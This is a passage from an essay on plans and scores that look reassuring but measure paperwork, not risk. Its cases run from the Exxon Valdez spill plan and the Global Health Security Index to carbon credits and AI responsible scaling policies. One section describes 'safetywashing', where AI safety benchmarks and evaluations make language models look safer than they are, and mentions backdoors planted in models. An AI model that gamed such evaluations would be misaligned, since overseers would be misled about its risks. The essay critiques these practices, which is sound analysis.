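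The terminal's spill record also looked better than it should have. Jim Woodle, a former Coast Guard officer who managed marine operations there, said its dedicated crew had responded to every sighting of oil. After Alyeska cut the crew, supervisors had to take people off other jobs to respond, so they were reluctant to do it and logged fewer spills. The falling numbers encouraged managers to think they hardly needed a response team. In 1984, Woodle warned Alyeska's president that the company might be unable to clean up a medium or large spill, and he lost his job within hours.

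A realistic drill can give far more evidence about whether a plan works than a quiet year can. If a working plan has a 90% chance of passing a drill and a useless plan has a 30% chance, one pass would raise an observer's confidence that the plan works from 50% to 75%. In the earlier example, the same increase would take about 120 quiet years. One failure would lower the observer's confidence from 50% to 12.5%.

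Alyeska's drills did reveal problems. In 1980 a deep-sea boom failed to inflate properly for the third drill running, though a state observer praised the exercise as very professional. In 1984 a federal observer wrote that the company did not seem to have treated the drill as a real spill. Its performance improved in 1986, but staff had spent at least a week preparing the equipment. Skinner and Reilly found that Alyeska had made too little use of such criticism. A regulator that required a safety case, which must rest on evidence, could have asked the company to explain these results before approving the plan.

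### Reports that list lessons without teaching them

When a disaster eventually tests the plan, officials usually promise to learn from it. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that many of the resulting "lessons learned" reports are fantasy documents too. Officials publish them to prove that somebody has done something, and then generally ignore them. It is hard to test whether anyone has learned from a rare event, so the reports are unlikely to be proved wrong.

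In a summary for The Society Pages, Birkland described several ways of acting after a disaster without learning from it. Politicians may change policy before anyone has investigated, as Congress did when it passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Investigators may produce an incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials, which was Birkland's view of the White House report on Hurricane Katrina. Or a government may investigate and change policy, but with little connection between the two. Interested parties often use the occasion to promote what they already wanted. Engineers, for instance, may conclude that the country needs more infrastructure.

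*Lessons We Don't Learn*, by Donahue and Tuohy, also discusses the Katrina report, which the White House presented in February 2006. Donahue and Tuohy wrote that its lessons, on planning, evacuation, communications, coordination and similar matters, surprised nobody in the emergency services. They thought that organisations identified lessons fairly easily but found them much harder to learn, and so repeated the same mistakes in one disaster after another. They described the evidence for this as anecdotal.

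Birkland's argument has a similar weakness, because critics can't easily show that an agency has failed to learn if outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. It is better to look for specific changes. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators traced the accident to foam that fell from a fuel tank and damaged a wing. NASA then had to inspect heat shields much more closely and take steps to prevent such damage. Birkland counted this as real learning. The investigators had identified a physical cause, and anyone with access could check whether NASA had dealt with it. Inspectors have much less to check when the recommendation is to "improve coordination".

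After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Alaska also replaced a vague promise with a capacity that inspectors could test. A law of June 1990 required operators to be able to have equipment in place within 72 hours for a 300,000-barrel spill, which is more than the *Exxon Valdez* lost. Equipment that arrives on time may still not recover most of the oil, since skimmers can work badly in rough water.

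### Does planning help even when the plan is unrealistic?

Emergency planners can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that people who write a plan together get to know each other, find out who owns which equipment and practise working as a team. These benefits could last even if the accident looks nothing like the scenario. On this view, critics who read only the document miss most of what planning achieves.

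The Prince William Sound spill offers some support for the reply. Alyeska's staff began preparing equipment within 20 minutes of hearing about the spill. The planners had also identified 136 sensitive places and worked out how much boom was needed to protect them, which was useful for a spill of any size. But they had not worked out how many people or how much time it would take to position the boom.

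Contacts and skills did not make up for these gaps. In the smaller scenario, Alyeska planned to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. According to Clarke, no major organisation put boom there for several days after the real spill. Local fishers asked Exxon and the state for help without success, then pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay. Fishers had also offered their boats and local knowledge on the first morning, but Exxon and the state did not meet with them until the fourth day to plan how to use these.

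One reason is that the people who responded often had not taken part in the planning. Many of the officials who reviewed the first plan had moved on, and Alyeska had replaced its specialist crew. Exxon took charge on the second day, using a company plan that contained nothing specific to the Sound. It had told the state in 1982 that it expected to manage any major spill from its own ships, but state officials apparently never considered what this would mean for Alyeska's plan. Planning can build useful relationships only among the people who take part, and those relationships help only if the same people are there when the accident happens.

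A single failure cannot show that planning is useless, especially when Clarke chose it because the response went badly. A fair test would compare similar accidents in places with and without plans. Guillén noted that Clarke also described disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. These cases support planning, but they do not show that an unrealistic plan helps.

Guillén also thought that Clarke wavered over whether unrealistic plans have no effect or make disasters worse. Guillén suspected that they make them worse, because people who trust a plan for coping with an accident may do less to prevent one. A plan could reduce the damage from an accident and also make one more likely. If contacts and skills reduce the damage by 20%, but false confidence makes an accident 30% more likely, the expected damage rises by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Nobody has measured either effect for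 Prince William Sound. The Coast Guard reduced its monitoring of tankers there during the quiet years, but budget cuts were partly responsible, so Alyeska's plan explains at most part of the reduction.

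## When scores measure the plan instead of the risk

Alaska's officials approved Alyeska's spill plan mostly because of what it said on paper. Anyone who funds or supervises work against a rare disaster is in a similar position. A donor funding pandemic preparedness in 50 countries cannot wait for a pandemic to find out which of them used the money well, so it counts laboratories, trained staff or written plans. Such a score is a proxy measure, used in place of a result that nobody can observe directly. Governments that work together need these scores to compare their contributions and notice who has done nothing, but the scores also give people a reason to do whatever raises them.

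### How a score redirects effort

Suppose a health ministry has 10 units of effort to divide between writing documents and running drills. Each unit of writing adds 1 to its preparedness score and cuts the risk by 0.5. Each unit of drills cuts the risk by 3 but adds only 0.2 to the score, because foreign assessors can read a plan more easily than they can judge a drill.

| How the ministry spends 10 units | Score | Cut in risk |
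|---|---|---|
| All on documents | 10 | 5 |
| Half on each | 6 | 17.5 |
| All on drills | 2 | 30 |

The ministry gets its best score by doing the least for safety, yet the score may have looked reliable before anyone cared about it. If every ministry once split its effort evenly, one with 5 units would have scored 3 and cut the risk by 8.75, and one with 20 units would have scored 12 and cut it by 35. Scores would have predicted the cut in risk perfectly. If a donor then started paying for high scores, a ministry with 10 units could raise its score from 6 to 10 by giving up drills, and its cut in risk would fall from 17.5 to 5. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it to control people's behaviour.

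Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect untested qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

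The size of the reward matters in the ministry's case too. Suppose the ministry values each unit of risk reduction at 1, and a donor pays it a bonus of b for each point of score. A unit of documents is then worth 0.5 + b to the ministry, and a unit of drills is worth 3 + 0.2b. Drills are worth more until b reaches 3.125, after which the ministry does best to abandon them entirely. A large bonus might make the ministry work harder, but the ministry would have to put 60 units into documents to reduce risk as much as 10 units of drills would.

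Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another. A government could have one office compile the paperwork and give another a fixed budget to run unscored drills. This would protect the drills from the scoring system, but it would depend on the second office's staff wanting to run them well.

### An index published just before a pandemic

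COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to check a preparedness score against a real disaster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the *Global Health Security Index* in October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan. The initiative developed the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Assessors used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, with an average of 40.2. The United States came first, with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second, but both then suffered heavy death tolls.

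The first studies found that the index did not predict which countries would do well. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Once the study adjusted for the share of people over 65 and other differences between countries, the index had no significant relationship with deaths. It was also a poor guide to how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Should policy makers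 trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2021) observed that the countries predicted to perform best were among the worst hit.

These comparisons were unfair to the index in several ways. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores. Countries with good surveillance also count more of their dead, as *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* points out, so a well-prepared country could look worse because its records were better. The results also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of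 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both age and missing records in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, instead of reported COVID-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. For example, a country that had 3,000 excess deaths but would have had 2,000 deaths at American rates gets a ratio of 1.5.

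Correcting for age changed the correlation between scores and excess death rates from 0.11 to −0.39, a moderate correlation in which higher scores went with lower death rates. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The United States still did poorly, with only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the study, had also co-led the index, which is a reason to check how well the result holds up.

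The result depends heavily on which death estimates are used. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the relationship between the overall index and deaths vanished. Other researchers had already criticized the IHME figures. *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023) relays a complaint from Ariel Karlinsky, one of several critics whose letters the journal had taken about a year to publish. Karlinsky had worked on WHO's rival estimates, but the critics had specific objections. For example, the IHME figures implied that Kenya, where the law requires people to register deaths, had identified only 3% of its COVID-19 deaths.

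### Is the index measuring preparedness or wealth?

Better death counts would not settle the whole dispute, because researchers using IHME data have also disagreed with each other. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021. After removing the variation in infection and fatality rates that they could attribute to factors such as age, income, population density and body weight, they tested whether 12 measures of preparedness explained the rest and found no meaningful link. Trust explained more, and they estimated that if people everywhere trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections. That estimate assumes trust itself caused the difference, but high-trust countries differ from others in many other ways.

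Income is hard to adjust for because rich countries can afford laboratories and also have other advantages in a pandemic. Removing everything associated with income may remove some of the benefit of the laboratories, while removing too little credits the index with the benefits of being rich. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income, but several members of Bollyky's team argued in 2024 that assessments of preparedness measures had to account for it properly.

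Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the argument over missing deaths by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was not statistically significant. Much of the original link seems to have reflected the difference between the two groups. However, splitting the sample makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample contained few poor countries, where preparedness might matter most.

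The strongest recent evidence for the index is a study that New Zealand researchers Boyd, Baker and Wilson published in December 2025 and summarise in *The Global Health Security Index*. The study separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions. Among the non-islands, after adjusting for income and corruption, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. The study used scores from 2019, which the pandemic could not have influenced. However, its death estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so the earlier dispute also applies to it.

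On islands, scores had no meaningful relationship with deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere. Many had weak health services but kept the virus out by closing their borders. Border closures earned little credit in the index, and one of its indicators favoured countries that had not restricted trade or travel because of disease.

Ledesma et al. and Boyd et al. both found that the "risk environment" category, which includes effective government, social conditions and public trust, was the part of the index that mattered most. In Ledesma's study, its correlation with the age-adjusted death ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.34 for the capacity to respond and −0.25 for early detection. Emergency planning had a correlation of −0.27 and exercising those plans only −0.12, so the data don't clearly support the assumption in the ministry example that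 drills are worth more than documents. However, a yes-or-no question about whether a country has held exercises may be a poor measure of their quality.

A government should therefore be careful about treating the index as a checklist. Even if countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, a country that gains 10 points by adopting new plans will not necessarily get the benefit that Boyd and colleagues estimated, because the plans will not give it the competent administration that usually accompanies a high score.

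*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) defends such indices on different grounds. It argues that their purpose is to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary but not sufficient" for a good response, and that governments cannot hold each other accountable for good leadership or public trust. Finding gaps is a sensible use of the answers to individual questions, but it is a poor defence of a league table with the United States at the top, since most readers will take a high rank as a prediction. The islands' experience also suggests that some of the capacities were not necessary where a country could close its borders.

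None of these studies tests Goodhart's law. COVID-19 arrived too soon after the index for governments to chase points, so the studies show only how good a proxy it was before anyone had much reason to aim for a high score. That may change. According to the GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), the average African score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026. African countries may be much safer, but the compilers also revised their framework between those years, and only outbreaks or realistic exercises can show how much of the gain is real.

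### Paying for emissions cuts that would have happened anyway

In carbon markets, people have had decades to respond to a proxy measure, and a good deal of money depends on it. A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions, and governments have used them to meet climate targets.

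A credit helps the climate only if the project is additional, meaning it would not have gone ahead without the money from credits. If a developer was going to build a wind farm anyway, selling credits for it changes only who can claim the emissions cut. Like the depth of a treaty, whether a project is additional depends on what would have happened otherwise. The developer has to estimate this baseline, and a higher baseline produces more credits. The buyer has little reason to object, because an empty credit supports the same advertising claim as a real one and may be cheaper.

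*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. It included only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar forests or households outside the project, and checked the emission cuts they found against the credits the projects had received. These projects accounted for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. About 812 million of them, or roughly five in six, probably did not represent real cuts.

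The share of cuts that were real was 68% for destroying the industrial waste gas HFC-23, 25% for preventing deforestation, 16% for destroying the industrial gas SF6, and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The studies found no statistically significant cuts for Chinese wind farms or American forest management.

The forest projects show how a developer can earn credits without changing anything. Under California's rules, the baseline was often the average amount of carbon in similar forests nearby. Owners who had logged their land lightly for decades, and so already had more carbon than average, could receive credits for the difference. In the cookstove projects, developers often relied on brief surveys, in which people may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Researchers in India gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households at random. About 40% of those households kept using the old stove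 too, and the new stoves made no significant difference to how much wood people burned.

Credits can even encourage pollution. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) reported that emissions of HFC-23 and SF6 increased at companies that took part in crediting. A factory that earns money for each tonne of waste gas it destroys has a reason to produce more of it. This is closer to Goodhart's law than anything in the pandemic studies, because here the reward changed what people did.

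The figure of one in six is a rough estimate. Probst and colleagues counted the wind and American forest projects as zero, which may be too low because a study can miss a small effect. But many of the studies ignored problems that would lower the figure, such as loggers moving to the next forest. The sample also includes many older projects, and newer rules may be better. Verra, which runs the largest voluntary crediting programme, argued in 2023 that several of the forest studies used comparison areas that did not reflect the threats facing the project forests. It has since introduced a method that sets baselines from region-wide data instead of letting developers choose the reference area.

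Verra's objection has some merit. Two research teams assessed the same 26 deforestation projects with different comparison areas, and their results for individual projects agreed only moderately. Overall, though, one team found that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other found 18.5%, so most of the credits were not real by either method. A 2025 review described the problems of offsets as "intractable", according to e-mc2.gr's *Carbon offsets fail to cut global heating due to ‘intractable’ systemic problems*. OGN News' *Carbon offset markets face systemic failure after 25-year review* attributes the 16% estimate to that review, but the estimate and the sample match those of Probst and colleagues, so the figure should not count as independent confirmation.

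Bad credits do the most harm when they replace real cuts. If a company that would have reduced its own emissions by 300 tonnes buys 300 credits instead, and 16% of them are real, emissions fall by only 48 tonnes. Better measurement can help. Of the cookstove methods Probst and colleagues reviewed, the one least likely to issue too many credits requires developers to meter the stoves or the fuel.

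### AI safety benchmarks that track general ability

Additionality is also a problem for benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers use to compare models. Suppose a company's new model scores 75 on a safety benchmark and its old one scored 60. If a model as generally capable as the new one would be expected to score 74 without special safety work, that work accounts for only one point of the 15-point gain.

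In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their results on tests of general ability and found that the two often rose together. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Greater ability can make a model safer in the ways a benchmark measures but more dangerous in other ways, so the total risk may not fall even when the score improves. And if a problem shrinks by itself as models improve, money for safety research would do more good elsewhere.

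One remedy is to choose a measure that general ability does not affect. Suppose one model gives each answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while a weaker model gives each answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. The first model scores better because it gets more answers right. Calibration error, which compares only stated confidence with actual accuracy, is zero for both.

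Ren and colleagues preferred this kind of design to asking researchers to adjust their results for general ability. Research on whether models cope with corrupted data had once used adjusted scores, but later work gradually returned to measures that improved with ability. The study did not cover some areas of safety that lacked established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden malicious behaviour planted in a model. The models it tested are also long out of date, so the exact correlations may have changed.

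*Safety Washing*, a more recent paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this criticism from benchmarks to the whole system of evaluation. It describes five ways evaluations can make language models look safer than they are in use, and argues that published results already contain evidence of each. It also proposes a "Safety Washing Index", a checklist outside auditors could use to judge how far to trust a company's safety results. Selective reporting is a risk in these results, and also in ratings of companies' safety frameworks when raters can see little beyond the text. The index could expose a company that reports only flattering tests, but if customers or regulators rewarded high scores on it, companies would have the same reason to focus on their scores as the ministry had to write documents.

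## Do weak plans block stronger ones or lead to them?

People who admit that a safety pledge or a benchmark is weak often defend it as a first step. Critics answer that stronger measures may never follow, because people stop asking for more once they think somebody is dealing with the problem.

Adopting a weak plan may block a stronger one or delay it. It may also make a stronger one more likely, by setting up institutions, training experts and getting people used to the idea of limits. Whether a strong plan followed isn't enough to show which effect the weak plan had, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

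The more good a weak plan does, the more it can reduce the chance of a stronger one and still be worth adopting. Suppose a strong plan would cut a risk by 60% and a weak one by 10%, and the strong plan has a 30% chance of adoption if nobody adopts the weak one first. The expected cut without the weak plan is 18%. With it, the expected cut is 60p + 10(1 − p), where p is the chance that the strong plan eventually replaces it. This equals 18 when p is 16%, so the weak plan could lower the chance of the strong one from 30% to 16% without reducing the expected cut. If the weak plan does nothing about the risk itself, it helps only if it raises p above 30%, and it does harm if p falls below that.

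Delay can do just as much harm. Suppose the risk is 1% a year, the weak plan would reduce it to 0.9%, and the strong plan, which would be ready in five years, would reduce it to 0.4%. Over those five years, the weak plan reduces the risk by a total of 0.5 percentage points. If it also delays the strong plan by one year, the risk that year is 0.9% instead of 0.4%, which cancels the whole benefit. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), which models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts, found a similar trade-off, in which letting firms regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

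### Small measures that crowd out large ones

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether firms can prevent strict environmental laws by adopting modest rules of their own. In experiments on voters, activists and government officials, modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This is a problem for anyone negotiating a voluntary pledge, because getting every company to sign often means asking for little, and the public may be more easily satisfied with a weak pledge if every company has signed it.

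In 2019, three researchers at American universities published six experiments on a similar effect in climate policy. Participants considered a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and a nudge, which is a measure that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. The nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In some experiments, one group could adopt the tax or nothing, while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, all participants decided on the two measures one at a time, in different orders.

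| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax alongside the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 402 people online, told that the tax would raise everyday prices | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online, told the same but offered a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online, deciding on one measure at a time | 61% | 43% |
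| 321 graduates of a public policy school, deciding on one at a time | 76% | 59% |

The pension nudge did not change support for the tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. When the tax came first, it did not reduce support for the nudge. The results for the policy graduates are more troubling because over half of the graduates in the full sample had held jobs that influenced public policy. The size of the effect varied. In a repeat of the first experiment with about 400 people, support fell only from 72% to 63%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

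The last experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered it after the nudge. When the researchers also explained that the nudge would do little about total emissions, support for the tax was 72%. When they explained instead that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes, it was 73%. Neither explanation reduced support for the nudge. Telling people how little a weak measure will achieve therefore seems to keep it from reducing support for a stronger one.

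People's own efforts can have the same effect as a new policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a campaign in Japan urged households to save electricity. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, used surveys of more than 14,000 people to study how thinking about their energy savings affected their support for climate policy. In one survey of about 12,000 people, half ticked off their energy-saving actions on a checklist. They were about 13% less likely than the other half to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford University (2017). If 50 in every 100 people would otherwise have supported the tax, about 43 or 44 would support it after completing the checklist.

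The checklist reminded people of their own progress but gave them no new information about climate change, and the effect was larger for those who had done more. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, some people in the comparison group had read about the campaign without getting a checklist. In New Zealand, researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties. They gave some of them information on how individuals could save energy and reduce waste, then asked everyone about national policies. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this information reduced support for climate policy in farming.

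### When small steps don't crowd out large ones

Other experiments have found no crowding out, or the opposite. In Iran and Australia, support for systemic climate policies held up when researchers varied how many individual and systemic measures they showed people. In the United States, two studies published in 2019 found that public support for a law can rise after companies announce they are adopting the practice it would require, such as selling cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that when companies act, people notice there is a problem to regulate.

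People may also support a stronger policy because they have seen a weaker one work. Among Swiss voters surveyed shortly before a 2021 vote on a climate law, those who thought earlier policies had been effective were more likely to support higher carbon prices, especially if they were conservative or did not consider climate change an important issue (Montfort, 2023). This is a correlation, though, and people who like climate policy in general may be more willing to believe that past policies worked.

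How people understand a small step seems to matter. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. People may then want to continue what they have started, rather than relax because they feel they have made progress.

Survey experiments are better at detecting whether weak plans block stronger ones than whether they lead to them. A participant can lose interest in a tax within minutes, but a weak treaty may need years to produce the inspectors, data and habits that make a stronger one possible. The surveys also leave out political argument. In a real dispute, supporters of the tax could tell voters how little the nudge would do, while the nudge's sponsors could advertise it for years. The experiments are good evidence that weak measures can reduce demand for strong ones,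 but they can't show which effect is larger over a decade.

### How the ozone treaties became stronger

The best-known example of a weak agreement leading to a strong one comes from the effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy ozone. Governments quickly tightened their agreements.

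| Year | Agreement | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | None |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve production and use by the late 1990s |
| 1990 | London changes | End them by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End them by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was insufficient because CFCs last for decades in the air. Suppose a year's emissions add 5% to the amount already there, while natural processes remove 1%, so the amount grows by 4% a year. If emissions halve, the amount still grows by 1.5% a year, and it stops growing only if emissions fall by 80%. In later assessments, UN agencies concluded that only the Copenhagen changes and those that followed put ozone-destroying chlorine on a long-term downward path.

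The protocol had some unusual features that helped governments to strengthen it. It required them to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, based on new science. A large majority could tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, and the change would bind every party without new ratification. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country gained less by leaving the work to others. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India then joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

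Conditions outside the treaty were also favourable. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes. In 1988, after a scientific panel found ozone losses beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The US government had also estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if the country acted alone, so the largest economy in the talks did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

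It is therefore hard to say how much the weak first agreements contributed. Governments might have negotiated a strict treaty in 1990 anyway, given the new science and the substitutes. But they would have had to start from nothing, whereas the existing procedure let them go from a 50% cut to a complete ban in three years. Climate negotiations also began with a framework convention, in 1992, but countries' latest pledges still fall far short of the goal. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, and many more companies and countries sell them. The comparison suggests that a weak first agreement is not enough when the stronger action needed later remains expensive.

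### Empty promises that other people use

A weak plan can also lead to change that its signatories did not want. In a 2005 article on the "paradox of empty promises", Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui analysed government repression from 1976 to 1999. Governments that ratified human rights treaties did not generally treat their citizens better, and some treated them worse. But countries with more ties to international campaigning organisations tended to improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that treaties gave human rights a legitimacy that activists could use even against governments that had signed for show.

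The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 largely because the Act recognised Europe's post-war borders, and its human rights clauses were not legally binding. Dissidents in Moscow then formed a group to monitor whether their government was complying with the clauses, and activists in Czechoslovakia cited them in their manifesto, Charter 77. The clauses gave these critics a standard to appeal to, but both governments still jailed many of them.

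Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that a company's talk about social responsibility can be useful even when it does not describe current practice, because managers, staff and critics may then push the company to live up to it. On this view, critics who punish every gap between words and deeds could discourage companies from announcing ambitious aims.

This only works if outsiders can see the gap and are free to complain about it. The statistics on human rights may partly reflect this, because governments that allow campaigning organisations are often more open to begin with. The aim must also stay in place. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause, critics could quote the promise, which forced the company to explain itself in public but did not restore the promise.

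### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

When such promises first appeared, people worried about AI argued over whether weak plans would block stronger ones or lead to them. METR, which tests AI models, set out a general version of these promises in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. It thought widespread adoption of good policies would make a catastrophe much less likely than under business as usual. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and described the policies as a first step that companies concerned about the risk could take themselves.

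Leahy and Alfour (2023), who ran the AI company Conjecture, had met many people in AI safety who privately thought that work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, should stop immediately. In public, these people endorsed scaling policies because a halt seemed politically impossible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying and argued that it made a halt less likely. Politicians and others had told them that most of the field disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to continue. In their view, a government that believed this would have little reason to choose a halt, which would be much more painful.

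A reader replied that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. This answers the charge of lying, at least for people who are open about what they want, but not the claim about consequences, because listeners may still take $15 as the campaigner's estimate of what workers need.

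A critic who worked on AI standards thought the scaling policies were poor risk management. In other dangerous industries, companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, search systematically for ways things could go wrong, and then show that the remaining risk is below the limit. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. The scaling policies instead listed capabilities that would trigger protections, with no estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be just below the trigger. The critic predicted that companies would lobby for weak versions and that policymakers would struggle to tell these from strong ones.

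An Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy took the opposite view, describing scaling policies as "pauses done right". The researcher argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, so they should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. Companies would adopt the policies first, and governments would then make them compulsory. The researcher also rejected the idea that campaigners have one chance to influence politicians and must not waste it on a weak measure, arguing that once a regulator exists, giving it more duties is easier than abolishing it.

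Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also expected the policies to make regulation easier by informing officials about existing practice and making serious precautions seem normal. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder. He guessed that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but he did not consider them a substitute for regulation and thought a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk further. He also worried that the word "responsible" might give people a false sense of security.

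In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who disclosed in the post that he is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He supported scaling policies because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. He acknowledged that governments might treat the policies as sufficient or copy them into law, but considered the risk fairly low. If there was strong political support for strict rules, he expected politicians to treat the industry's rules as a minimum. Without that support, he thought rules that included a conditional pause would be a large improvement.

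The weakness in this argument is that it treats political support as fixed. Malhotra and colleagues had found that voluntary programmes can reduce support for stricter rules, including among officials. Karnofsky and Christiano did state plainly that the policies were not enough, the precaution that worked in the carbon tax experiments. But far fewer people read long posts on specialist forums than hear a company describe its own policy. In a podcast that October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed some sympathy for people who wanted to stop, but called their position extreme and said it "doesn't make much sense to me either".

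### What happened to the policies

Some of the defenders' predictions came true. Other companies adopted similar policies, and the idea then influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Without working examples, officials might have taken longer to write these laws. Karnofsky's worry has also partly come true, since the laws rely heavily on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

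The defenders were less successful with the pause. They had hoped that conditions for stopping would become more precise, spread to other companies and eventually become compulsory. Instead, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any government had made it binding. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between two people who followed the field closely, one gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would specify tests and some protections for its fourth safety level within two years, provided no model reached the third level first. The other roughly agreed but worried about the remaining 40%, in which critics would ease off because of a promise whose details the company never supplied. A model triggered the third level's protections within two years, so the forecast no longer applied. By early 2025, though, a reader who had found the original case for the policies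 mostly reasonable thought it looked worse, partly because Anthropic had still not set out its requirements for the fourth level.
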